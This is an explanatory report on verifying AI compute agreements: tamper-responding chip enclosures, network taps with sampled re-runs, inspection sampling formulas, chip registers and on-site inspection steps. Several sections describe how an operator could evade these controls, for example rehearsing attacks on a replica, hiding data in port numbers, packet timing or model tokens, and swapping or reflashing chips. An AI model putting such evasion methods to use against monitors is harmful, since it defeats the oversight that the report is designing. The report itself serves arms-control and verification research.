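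Petrie and colleagues say that early versions of their design "may need to compromise on security". According to the 2024 report, it was unclear whether states could defeat the best existing enclosures, but by April 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought that they probably could. They could not estimate the cost per device, which matters a lot to an attacker who needs thousands of chips. The best evidence in the enclosures' favour comes from four security devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, that hold the highest American certification for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, though researchers did break an older IBM device. However, none of the four has to cool an AI accelerator, as an enclosure for AI chips would.

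No published test appears to show how well a complete flexHEG device withstands a skilled attacker. The 2024 memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. A team was already building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, but Petrie and colleagues said it was not meant to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed measurements of power use, but they don't report how it performed under attack. In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering, which covers flexHEG, as "requires R&D", meaning that it still lacked a working prototype.

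### Combining self-disabling chips with inspections

The 2024 memo expressed hope that flexHEG could remove the need for human inspections, but longer reports by flexHEG's designers recommend random inspections, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers alongside the hardware.

Chips that disable themselves make physical attacks expensive, because each failed attempt destroys a chip. Suppose a workshop bypasses the enclosure half the time and destroys the chip otherwise. It would have to attack about 20,000 chips to unlock 10,000, and the operator would need to explain 10,000 destroyed chips to the next inspector. It could perhaps report a few as lost, but not thousands.

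Inspections in turn can catch attacks that the sensors miss. If a state learned to open the enclosure without setting off the response, inspectors might still find a cut or a repaired seal, and they could take sample devices apart to check that the sensors and antifuses still work. Inspections don't help with smuggled chips, or after a state has expelled the inspectors. Those cases are the main reason for wanting the mechanism, and in them it has to work without inspections as a backup.

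Petrie and Aarne's own development plan begins with tamper evidence. The first project is an enclosure with seals, locks and cameras that shows signs of having been opened, which they think could be ready for data centers within one to three years. A separate project might develop an enclosure that disables the chip and can withstand an openly hostile state. Petrie and Aarne suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better placed to judge whether this is feasible.

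## The case against relying on evidence from the chip

A third view holds that rival states should not rely on what an AI chip reports, however well its makers protect it. Cankaya argues for this view in a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The paper assumes the hardest case, in which each side is a government acting together with all its domestic companies. One side operates the data center and wants to break the rules secretly. The other side wants to catch violations, but would also steal the operator's models and customer data if it could. Cankaya published the paper's design as a draft and asks specialists to point out mistakes.

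### Why inspecting silicon is not enough

An inspector can prove that a chip is untrustworthy by finding a backdoor, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the chip can be trusted. Cankaya gives the example of a type of sabotage, already demonstrated by researchers, that changes only the chip's dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical behaviour. It adds no circuitry and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would probably miss it, and so could an inspector who took the chip apart and compared its circuits with the published design.

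Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, who reviewed ways to check a chip's design and manufacture and concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Such an attacker might hide a flaw in a circuit design that the chipmaker bought from another firm, or swap a piece of silicon inside the package. An update can't repair this kind of sabotage once the chip is in use.

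Cankaya reports that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One review found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

Even if someone could design a trustworthy AI chip, it would take years to reach data centers, and Cankaya wants a system that states can add to existing chips within weeks or months. Someone could also tamper with the chip after it is installed. Seals and secret keys help, but Cankaya doubts they will soon give full assurance against a state whose abilities the verifier doesn't fully know, and thinks they may never. Cankaya's paper therefore assumes that someone guards the hardware.

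### What to guard, what to sample and what to distrust

The design sorts everything in the data center by how the verifier should treat it.

| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | People who enter or leave, and the devices they touch; the outer perimeter; the cabling of the verifier's taps and sensors; suspicious radio signals or sound from the servers |
| Occasional inspection of random samples | Optical parts that copy or direct traffic; the verifier's analog sensors; the origin of each monitoring device; any anti-tamper seals |
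| No trust, even after inspection | Any processor that the country relying on it did not make and assemble itself; any software that it neither wrote nor can check by mathematical proof |

Optical parts are easier to inspect than processors because they contain no logic. The simplest fibre splitter, which sends the same light down two cables, is made of fused glass strands, and an inspector can check it under a microscope.

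Taken literally, the last row would leave a country without its own chip factories with no processor it could trust. Even a country with factories would find some parts difficult. Each monitoring device needs a processor to turn pulses of light into data, and Cankaya says it takes years to secure a supply of such processors for a single country's use. The system, however, is meant to be ready in months. The proposed remedy is to build each monitor from several simple devices from different suppliers and compare their outputs, so that an attacker would have to corrupt all of them.

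### Recording traffic and re-running samples

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. Cankaya proposes putting taps on the cables that connect groups of AI servers to the outside, with perhaps a few hundred accelerators in each group. As requests go in and answers come out, the tap computes a hash of each batch of data, signs the hash and sends it to the verifier. The tap doesn't interpret the data or send the data themselves anywhere.

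A fibre splitter gives the operator an identical copy of everything the tap sends. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic to confirm that the tap leaks nothing else. The operator must also keep the original data, or be able to reproduce them, and write a manifest stating which hashes belong to which piece of work.

Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the data they were computed from. The data go into a sealed environment in the operator's building, where at least three small computer clusters examine them, including one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier, and one by a third party. Each cluster checks that the data match the hashes, re-runs the declared work, and checks that the work followed the rules, for example by confirming that the AI model was on an approved list. The clusters release a result only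 if their findings match. If they find nothing wrong, the verifier might receive only the list of hashes it chose.

An operator that cannot produce matching data fails the check. If the re-run gives a different output, someone has to investigate, because the operator may have lied about the work or the equipment may have malfunctioned. A disagreement among the clusters also leads to an investigation, and no result leaves the room.

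Re-running the work is difficult because AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. To make the results reproducible, the operator has to log details such as the software version and how many requests the chip handled together. The verifier also needs a lot of computing power, which it may only be able to get from accelerators it doesn't trust. Cankaya proposes having a small trusted device give the accelerator the inputs but withhold the output that the operator claimed, so that a sabotaged accelerator can't forge a match.

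Random sampling keeps the amount of re-running small. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator that misreports one record in a thousand, no matter how many records there are.

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the sealed environment. This cryptographic method would let the operator show that it did a computation correctly without revealing the data, but the proofs are still slow to produce. In a test that Cankaya cites, one GPU took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

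### Attacks rehearsed on a replica

Random checks are a weaker deterrent if the operator can practise tampering. Cankaya points out that a state could secretly build a replica of the whole system and attack it until it found a reliable method. Failed attempts would carry little risk because no inspector would see them. The state would then use only proven methods on the real system, so inspectors couldn't count on it to make mistakes.

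Cankaya replies that the attacker would still have to defeat every layer of defence at the same time, on every attempt. The attacker would have to make a tap produce false hashes that survived later checks, because the verifier would notice if the tap were switched off and the hashes stopped. The verifier can return to old records, so those checks might use newer software than the attacker had rehearsed against.

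How much this helps depends on how well the attacker has rehearsed. Suppose there are four layers that fail independently, and a rehearsed attack beats each one 90 percent of the time. The attack would beat all four about 66 percent of the time, but an operator that had to repeat it ten times would have less than a 2 percent chance of staying hidden. If more practice raised the success rate to 99 percent per layer, that chance would rise to about 67 percent. A flaw shared by several layers would raise the attacker's chances further.

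The verifier's best protection is probably whatever the operator can't copy. The operator can't learn from a replica when inspectors will arrive or which servers they will open. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) suggests announcing that the sensors exceed a certain sensitivity without saying by how much. The operator could then rehearse against its best guess at their sensitivity, but wouldn't know whether the real sensors were better.

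Attackers' ability to rehearse is a bigger problem for a system that relies on chip logs alone, because a single firmware exploit that works on every chip of the same type may be enough to defeat it.

### The Oxford gateway

An earlier design by Cankaya and colleagues, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026, gives more detail on recording traffic. It proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" at the boundary between a data center and the outside world. Like the taps in the later paper, the device sends hashes to the verifier and uses fibre splitters so that each side can check the other's equipment. Neither side has to trust the other's processors.

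The gateway also rewrites traffic to remove hidden messages. An operator could encode information in the port numbers that label each connection or in the gaps between packets, so the gateway replaces the port numbers with random ones and releases packets on a fixed schedule. If one side chose the random numbers, it could hide messages in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

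The design is narrower than Cankaya's later system. It is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the data center, and doesn't directly prevent the work itself. It also relies on a separate facility to re-run samples and assumes that physical guarding is already in place.

Some information could still escape through the AI model's answers. If re-runs have to tolerate small rounding differences, the operator can hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the unit of text that a model produces. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faking hardware failures would let the operator send only about a kilobit a day. Exact re-runs would close the larger leak, which is why Cankaya's later paper relies on them.

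### Guards in place of trust in the chip

This view has much in common with Shavit's proposal. Both assume a covert adversary and rely on random samples that the operator can't predict. The operator must also keep records and explain the ones the verifier selects.

Shavit's inspectors examine chips to decide whether to believe the chips' logs, whereas Cankaya lets the operator run any firmware on the chip and monitors what passes through its cables. This helps against a class break, but the building needs constant guarding, while Shavit's inspectors can leave between visits. Cankaya recommends that researchers "strongly" lower the priority of building AI chips that two rival states can both trust.

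Others would keep the chip as one source of evidence among several. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of checking: security features on the chip, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. They think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margins of error, because these features give the clearest view of what a chip does. But they expect that operators could get around both the on-chip and the off-chip layers until research advances substantially, so on their account taps are not yet a safe substitute for evidence from the chip.

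### Costs and untested parts

Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent, and ideally less than 1 percent, of the price of the hardware it monitors. Storage looks affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year of outgoing traffic from a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would take about €22.5 million in hard drives, which is under 1 percent of the data center's cost. They used deliberately wasteful assumptions, so the real figure could be much lower.

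Taps are useful only if the operator can't send data around them, for instance with a hidden radio transmitter or through the power lines. MIRI proposes using metal enclosures, jammers, sensors and unannounced inspections to limit secret communication to a few kilobits per second, since blocking all of it would cost far more. At five kilobits per second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters would take over three years. The parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' price.

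That estimate leaves out guards and inspections, which may cost more than the parts. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment each time. MIRI's estimates also come from a three-week study. It left open whether even destructive inspection would give the verifier an advantage over an operator that hides hardware well.

Nobody appears to have built the full system and tested it against attack. Financial exchanges already use network taps, and researchers have built a device that removes hidden messages from fast network traffic. But Cankaya says no one has yet made a version with the fixed circuitry that a treaty would probably require. It is also unclear how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and how much of a data center's traffic the verifier could explain by re-running declared work.

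Training is harder to monitor than the everyday use of finished models. The accelerators in a large training run exchange enormous amounts of data, so the verifier would have to put one perimeter around the entire cluster or tap its fastest internal cables. Engineers are still testing whether they can tap those cables at a reasonable cost. This gap is serious because many proposed agreements would limit training.

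### Hidden chips and shutdown as a last resort

Cankaya and colleagues do not cover the search for hidden data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider that search the weakest part of enforcing an AI agreement. They report that satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Smugglers could easily stay below that threshold.

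Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about known sites, partly because inspectors who can't tell what the chips are doing can insist that the operator turn them off. Checking that a building has no power is much easier than checking what a million chips have computed. But *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a shutdown would also end the income from permitted uses. This would make restraint much more expensive for states, and they might be less willing to agree to it.

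## How many chips inspectors must sample

The number of chips inspectors must check at random depends mainly on what share of the chips the operator has altered.

Suppose the operator has altered a fraction *f* of its chips, and an inspector who always recognises an altered chip checks *n* of them at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on an unaltered chip, so all *n* checks do so with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The detection probability is therefore

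1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If the operator has altered 1 percent of its chips, 100 checks have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and 299 checks have a 95 percent chance. The formula doesn't include the total number of chips, so 299 checks would also give a 95 percent chance for a million chips if 1 percent of them were altered. When the altered fraction *f* is small, an inspector needs about 3/*f* checks for a 95 percent chance and about 4.6/*f* for 99 percent.

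### Sampling from a known stock

The formula treats each check as a random draw from the whole stock, so an inspector could pick the same chip twice. This makes little difference when the sample is a small share of the stock, but when it is a large share, the formula overstates how many chips inspectors must check. Nuclear inspectors, who count containers of material, use a version that accounts for the size of the stock.

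If inspectors check *n* of *N* chips without repeats, any particular altered chip escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. If there are *D* altered chips, they all escape with probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*. Setting this equal to *b*, the chance of failure that the verifier will accept, and solving for *n* gives

*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*D*)).

This is an approximation because the escapes are not quite independent. If one altered chip escapes, all *n* checks fall among the other *N* − 1 chips, so the next altered chip is slightly more likely to be caught. Wendelberger (2022), in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, warns that the approximations auditors use for nuclear material can give sample sizes that are too large or too small. For the large chip stocks considered here, the formula above gives a sample size at most one or two chips larger than the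 exact calculation does.

The table shows how many chips inspectors must check, from a stock of 100,000, for a 95 percent chance of detecting tampering. That stock is about the size of the Colossus 1 data center in September 2024, which Epoch AI put at 100,000 H100 equivalents. The last column assumes that inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine.

| Altered chips | Checks if inspectors recognise every altered chip | Checks if they recognise half |
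|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 299 | 598 |
| 100 | 2,950 | 5,900 |
| 10 | 25,900 | 51,800 |
| 1 | 95,000 | Impossible |

The verifier doesn't know how many chips the operator has altered, so it has to set *D* to the smallest number of altered chips it is determined to catch. According to Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the IAEA bases this choice on a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is roughly what a first bomb would take. The agency calculates its chance of finding a defective item when there are enough defective items to yield that quantity.

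### When inspectors miss altered chips

If inspectors recognise an altered chip with probability *d*, the first formula becomes 1 − (1 − *df*)^*n*. Halving *d* has about the same effect as halving the number of altered chips, so it roughly doubles the number of checks needed. If only one chip is altered and *d* is 0.5, inspectors who check every chip once have only a 50 percent chance of finding it.

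The doubling assumes that inspectors miss each altered chip independently. But "inspectors recognise half" could also mean that there is an even chance that they can recognise the operator's method of tampering at all. If they can't, every altered chip passes. Under this second interpretation, 299 checks would have a 47.5 percent chance of detecting the tampering, and no number of further checks could raise that above 50 percent. A verifier that is unsure about its inspection method would probably do better to improve it, or add a different one, than to examine more chips in the same way.

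Nuclear inspectors combine quick and thorough tests. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA can measure the material in an item without damaging it, with an uncertainty of 1 to 10 percent, and sends samples from some items for laboratory analysis that is about ten times as precise. Chip inspectors could do something similar. Suppose they can detect 20 percent of altered chips by looking quickly at the seals and markings, and 95 percent by examining the chips in a laboratory. If 1 percent of the chips are altered, 600 quick checks and 200 laboratory examinations of different chips would together give inspectors just over a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. The right mix depends on how long each kind of check takes in a working data center.

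Chips also differ in computing power. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, note that the IAEA's usual formula assumes that every item in a group contains the same amount of material, which is rarely exactly true. A similar problem arises in data centers with several generations of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per TPU. An operator that needed the computing power of 1,000 H100s would have to alter only 400 of these TPUs.

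The verifier can respond by sampling the stronger chips more heavily. Suppose half of the 100,000 chips are H100s and half are TPUs of this kind. If inspectors sampled both types at the same rate, they would need about 750 checks to be 95 percent sure of finding at least one of 400 altered TPUs. If they checked about 370 TPUs and 150 H100s, about 520 chips in total, they would have the same chance of catching the violation, whichever type the operator altered.

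### How many altered chips would matter

Finding ten altered chips among 100,000 takes a lot of work, but a verifier concerned only with large training runs may not need to find them. By Shavit's figures, ten H100s working perfectly for a year could train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. At the same speed, ten H100s would need almost 1,600 years to match it, and finishing in a year would take about 16,000 H100s. An operator hiding a year-long run of that size among 100,000 chips would have to use about one chip in six, so a reliable inspector who checked 17 chips would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was used.

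A few altered chips matter more when they are enough to break the rule. Shavit acknowledges that someone could do substantial harm by training a small model or by training an existing large one a little further. Running a copy of a dangerous model takes far less hardware than training it. If an export rule applies to every chip, diverting a few hundred violates it, whatever they are used for.

As chips get faster and training methods improve, training a model of a given ability takes fewer chips, so a verifier concerned with that ability would need to sample more chips. Shavit expects the most worrying training runs to stay close in scale to the largest of their time, for which small samples are enough.

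### Shavit's calculation for training runs

Shavit adapted the basic formula to training runs, which may leave evidence on some of the chips they use and not on others. The equation gives *s*, the number of chips that inspectors must sample in each monitoring period:

*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *x*)] × (*M*/*T*), where *x* = (*H*/*aTC*)(1 − e^(−*rM*)).

This section uses *M* and *r* where Shavit uses *T*ₘ and *f*, to avoid confusion with the symbol for the tampered fraction. The fraction with the two logarithms comes from solving the basic formula for the number of checks. In it, *p* is the detection probability the verifier wants, and *x* is the chance that one random check finds evidence.

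The calculation of *x* starts with *H*, the number of operations above which the rules apply to a training run. A chip performs *a* operations a day, so a run of that size lasting *T* days needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips. Dividing by *C*, the number of chips the operator owns, gives the minimum share of its chips used in the run. A chip provides evidence against the operator only if it has saved a fingerprint of the forbidden model. Chips save *r* fingerprints a day on average, at random moments, so the chance that a chip has saved at least one in a monitoring period of *M* days is 1 − e^(−*rM*). The last factor, *M*/*T*, accounts for spreading the checks over the run's successive monitoring periods.

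For example, Shavit considers a projected run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations on H100s, each performing 10^15 operations a second. To finish in a year, the run needs about 4,030 chips, or 4 percent of a stock of 100,000. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, it has a 95 percent chance of saving one within 30 days. That makes *x* about 3.8 percent, and inspectors need about 60 samples a year, or five a month, for a 90 percent chance of catching the run.

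The required number of samples rises steeply for smaller runs and larger stocks:

| Training run | Operations | H100s needed to finish in a year | Samples a year from 100,000 chips | Samples a year from 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 19 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
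| Projected | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected | 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

Chinchilla, named in Shavit's title, is a language model that DeepMind described in 2022. The caption of Shavit's table gives *T* as 30 days, but the table's numbers are correct only if the monitoring period is 30 days and the training run lasts a year.

Under the assumptions behind the table, the verifier needs about 2.4 samples a year for every run of size *H* that the whole stock could complete in a year. The number of samples is therefore proportional to the stock's total computing power. If every chip became twice as fast, the verifier would need twice as many samples for the same number of chips.

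The guarantee covers runs of at least 2*H* operations. A fingerprint saved before the run reaches *H* doesn't incriminate the operator, who might have stopped there, so only the second half of the run leaves useful evidence. A verifier that wants to catch runs of a given size must therefore set *H* at half that size, which doubles the number of samples. But Shavit assumes that every chip works at full speed without interruption. Real training is less efficient and needs more chips, which makes it easier to catch.

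Stretching the run over a longer time does not help the operator much. The operator could use a tenth of the chips for ten times as long, but inspectors would then have ten times as many rounds in which to find them. Shavit calculates that even a hundredfold stretch would lower the detection probability by less than 5 percent. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either. Each chip is less likely to have saved a fingerprint, but the total expected number of fingerprints stays the same. Because those fingerprints are spread over more chips, inspectors are more likely to find one.

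The 90 percent figure is the chance of detecting the run at some point before it ends. With five samples a month, as in the example above, each round has less than a 20 percent chance of detecting it, so the verifier may not learn of the run until many months after it began.

Shavit's equation also relies on chips saving fingerprints correctly. If the operator has disabled logging on every chip in the run, the inspector has to recognise the tampering instead. The 95 percent chance of finding a fingerprint is then replaced by *d*, the chance of recognising an altered chip. If *d* is one half, the inspector needs almost twice as many samples.

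### Inspectors for the world's chips

Shavit used the equation to estimate how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a threshold of about 10^25 operations. For a 90 percent chance of detection within 30 days of a run's completion, inspectors would have to sample roughly 232,000 chips a year. Shavit suggests that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if operators sent them to a central site. At that rate, the system would need about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

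The world now has more chips than Shavit assumed, but they are weaker. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, or about one H100 per chip. With these figures and the same threshold, Shavit's equation gives about 154,000 samples a year, or 154 inspectors. This is lower than Shavit's result because 20 million H100s have only two-thirds of the computing power in the original estimate.

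That figure for the stock is already out of date. Epoch AI reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would reach the equivalent of about 50 million H100s by the end of 2026. Inspectors would then need about 386,000 samples a year, which would take 386 people at Shavit's pace. Neither Shavit nor Epoch AI makes these calculations, and the 2026 figures are extrapolations.

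Inspectors would need far fewer samples if governments set a higher threshold and controlled only the largest runs. If the goal were to catch any run at least as large as Grok 4's, *H* would be 2.5 × 10^26 operations, and the same 50 million H100 equivalents would require about 15,300 samples a year, or 15 inspectors. Controlling runs the size of Chinchilla's would take thousands of inspectors.

Shavit gives the rate of 1,000 chips per inspector as a plausible guess, but it could easily be wrong by a large factor if inspectors have to open servers or send chips to a laboratory. Each sample also creates work for the operator, which has to account even for fingerprints from small permitted runs, because a single fingerprint doesn't reveal the size of the run. Still, Baker's rough calculations suggest that the direct costs of inspecting data centers for large-scale AI development would be similar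 to or lower than those of nuclear non-proliferation inspections.

### Chips missing from the register

All these formulas assume that inspectors draw from a complete list of chips. A chip missing from the list cannot be selected, however large the sample.

Shavit proposes an international register that records the owner of every chip. Governments would start at the factories, because fewer than two dozen in the world could make suitable chips in 2023. They would monitor production and then follow the silicon through cutting and packaging to the final owner. If anything went missing, the last holder would be responsible. Owners would report resales and damaged chips, and the verifier would investigate if an owner reported losing a large number. Each inspection would also check the register, because an owner who had secretly sold a chip couldn't produce it when asked.

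No one can build such a register from existing sales figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that chip companies don't consistently disclose exact sales, and in most of its ranges the highest plausible figure is about twice the lowest. It also doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. The register would have to begin with new production, and governments would have to trace millions of older chips separately.

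Even a perfect scheme for sampling registered chips would miss smuggled chips, and there could be many of them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Even at the low end, those chips running at full speed for a year could do about 18 training runs the size of Grok 4's.

Comparing different countries' trade records can reveal some gaps in the chip register. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A verifier could use the discrepancy to estimate how much is missing from the register, but not to locate the chips.

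At known sites, inspectors can also sample chips from the racks and look them up in the register. If 1 percent of the chips in a building are unregistered, 299 such checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. For unknown sites, the verifier depends on intelligence, tips and satellite searches.

Some chips might be on the register but exempt from inspection. Shavit accepts that this may be necessary at first, because AI chips are also used for work such as climate modelling, which the firmware can't easily distinguish from AI training. Inspectors could then vouch only for the chips the operator let them monitor. Shavit hopes verifiers would use their leverage to shrink the exempt share over time.

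Baker reports that the IAEA takes fewer samples at a state's declared sites once it has concluded that the state has no secret ones. The reasoning is that a state has less to gain from diverting nuclear material if it has nowhere to process it. This would be a risky precedent for chips, because an operator can use an altered chip for forbidden work without moving it.

### Tampering concentrated in one hall

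An operator might alter all the chips in one hall and none elsewhere. This makes no difference if inspectors draw individual chips from the whole register, but they may be tempted to save time by visiting only a few halls.

Suppose 100,000 chips are spread across 100 halls of 1,000, and the operator has altered every chip in one hall. If inspectors pick ten halls at random and check 30 chips in each, they make 300 checks but have only a 10 percent chance of picking the altered hall. With 72 chips to a rack, the 1,000 altered chips fit into 14 of about 1,390 racks. Inspectors who checked every chip in five random racks would do even worse, with about a 5 percent chance of finding an altered chip after 360 checks.

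Inspectors can address this problem by spreading the same number of checks across more halls. Checking one chip in every hall would take only 100 checks and would be certain to expose the altered hall. Checking three in every hall would also catch most mixed strategies. For example, if the operator had altered a tenth of the chips in each of ten halls, those 300 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding an altered chip. The drawback is that inspectors need access to every hall, including those the operator considers most sensitive.

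Plant inspectors have the same difficulty with insects that gather in one part of a cargo. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments*, one of the International Standards for Phytosanitary Measures, has a separate method for clustered pests based on the beta-binomial distribution, which lets the share of infested items vary from place to place. Chip inspectors could use the same distribution if they had to take several chips from each rack they opened.

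### Swaps after selection

Random selection loses its advantage if the operator learns before the inspection which chips have been chosen. If 1 percent of a stock of 100,000 chips are altered, a random sample of 299 will include about three of the 1,000 altered chips. The operator would need to replace or repair only those, and could leave the other altered chips as they were.

Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would compare each chip's serial number with the one they requested. The number is often burned into the chip and can be read both physically and through software. The physical reading matters more, because altered firmware might report whatever number the operator wanted. An untampered chip swapped in for the requested one would have the wrong number unless the operator forged it. But the comparison wouldn't stop the operator from undoing the tampering on the requested chip, for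 example by reloading approved firmware.

Inspectors can prevent most swaps by waiting until they are inside the building to choose which chips to sample, then going straight to those chips. If neither side trusts the other to choose at random, the two can combine secret numbers to make the selection, as in the Oxford gateway. Where inspectors can't reach the chips at once, they can put seals on the racks and cameras on the doors. Shavit's alternative of sending chips to a neutral site needs the same precautions, because the operator's staff would otherwise handle the selected chips first.

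An operator could also claim that a selected chip had failed and been thrown away. Since the operator may have to explain only three chips, the excuse could sound reasonable. The verifier could require operators to keep broken chips until inspectors have seen them, and count a missing chip as an unresolved check.

### Violations spread over several owners

Several companies could each contribute some of their chips to one forbidden run. Shavit worries about this especially under international agreements, because a government might order its companies to take part.

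The run that needs 4,030 chips for a year could be split among ten companies, each with 100,000 chips and contributing 403. If one of these companies did the whole run alone, an inspector who took 60 samples a year from it would have a 90 percent chance of catching the run. If all ten shared the run, an inspector who took 60 samples from only one of them would have about a 20 percent chance. Taking 60 samples from each of the ten would bring the chance back to about 90 percent.

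Sharing the run among owners therefore defeats a verifier that audits only some of them. Shavit proposes monitoring every owner and treating the world's chips as one stock, which takes many more samples and is probably feasible only for the largest runs. Concentrated ownership makes this a little easier. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so agreements with those five companies would cover most of it. The remaining 29 percent would still be enough for hundreds of training runs the size of Grok 4's each year.

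The owner of a chip is often not its user. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. A developer could rent chips from several owners, none of whom knew about the whole training run. To find the run, the verifier would have to compare fingerprints and training records from all the owners. The register would also need to show who was renting each chip as well as who owned it.

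## How accelerators can be inspected in a working data center

Once the verifier knows how many chips to sample, its inspectors have to reach them. In a working data center, the chosen chips are under cooling equipment, running someone's job, and close to data that the operator doesn't want outsiders to see.

The most detailed inspection procedure is in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which describes how American export officials or accredited auditors could check that chips are where their owner says they are. Shavit describes the steps for finding tampering, which inspectors can carry out during the same visit.

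### Documents and notice

Before the visit, the company sends the export licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and logs of when the chips arrived. It also names the staff who will accompany the inspectors. These documents can reveal contradictions, such as the same chip listed at two sites, but a careful smuggler can forge the documents.

Inspectors also need a list of the site's chips from a source other than the operator. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the American government's export records show how many chips a company has received over time, which may differ from how many it has on site now. Only data centers with a special export authorisation have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Even a rough count can help, because if a building is far too small for the chips it supposedly holds, there has probably been a violation.

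Asking for documents also warns the operator that a visit is coming. A verifier looking for tampering would do better to collect inventories and rack maps on a regular schedule, so its inspectors can arrive without warning.

### Selecting chips and freezing movements

Once inside, the inspectors choose serial numbers at random and stop anyone from moving hardware until the inspection ends. Baker suggests posting inspectors at the exits to check whatever leaves the building or a room they haven't yet inspected, because staff could otherwise move unregistered chips from room to room ahead of them. Baker also suggests having inspectors compare the building with its declared layout, in case it has secret rooms, and requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives. Without that rule, a storage site could always claim to have just shipped the chip that inspectors asked for.

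Even if the doors are watched, an operator could restore the approved firmware over the network while the inspectors walk to the rack. The inspectors could ask the operator to disconnect the network it uses to manage the chips, but altered firmware might still restore the approved version on a timer.

### Confirming that the chip is real

Inspectors can easily compare a label with a list, but this check is also easy to defeat. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the scheme used non-working replica servers to stand in for equipment that had already gone to China. The replicas allegedly had manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during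 the inspection.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the company representatives' credentials, examining the stickers for signs of tampering, and testing that the equipment works. For stronger confirmation, the inspectors can request remote attestation from a powered-on chip, the signed statement of its identity and firmware, which a sticker can't produce.

A replica with a network connection might still pass by forwarding the challenge to the real chip in another country and returning its response. To prevent this, inspectors could disconnect the server from the network and send the challenge over their own cable. This would expose an empty box or a relay, but not a device that held a key stolen from the real chip.

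Inspectors should finish the digital checks before anyone removes the hardware, because attestation requires a running chip and a close physical examination requires one that is switched off.

### Examining the outside

NVIDIA's 72-chip racks hold four accelerators per tray, and a technician can slide a tray out after disconnecting its power, network and coolant. With the tray open, inspectors can look for broken seals, added wires, unfamiliar components and fresh solder. They can't see the accelerators themselves, because each lies under a cold plate, a metal block that coolant flows through.

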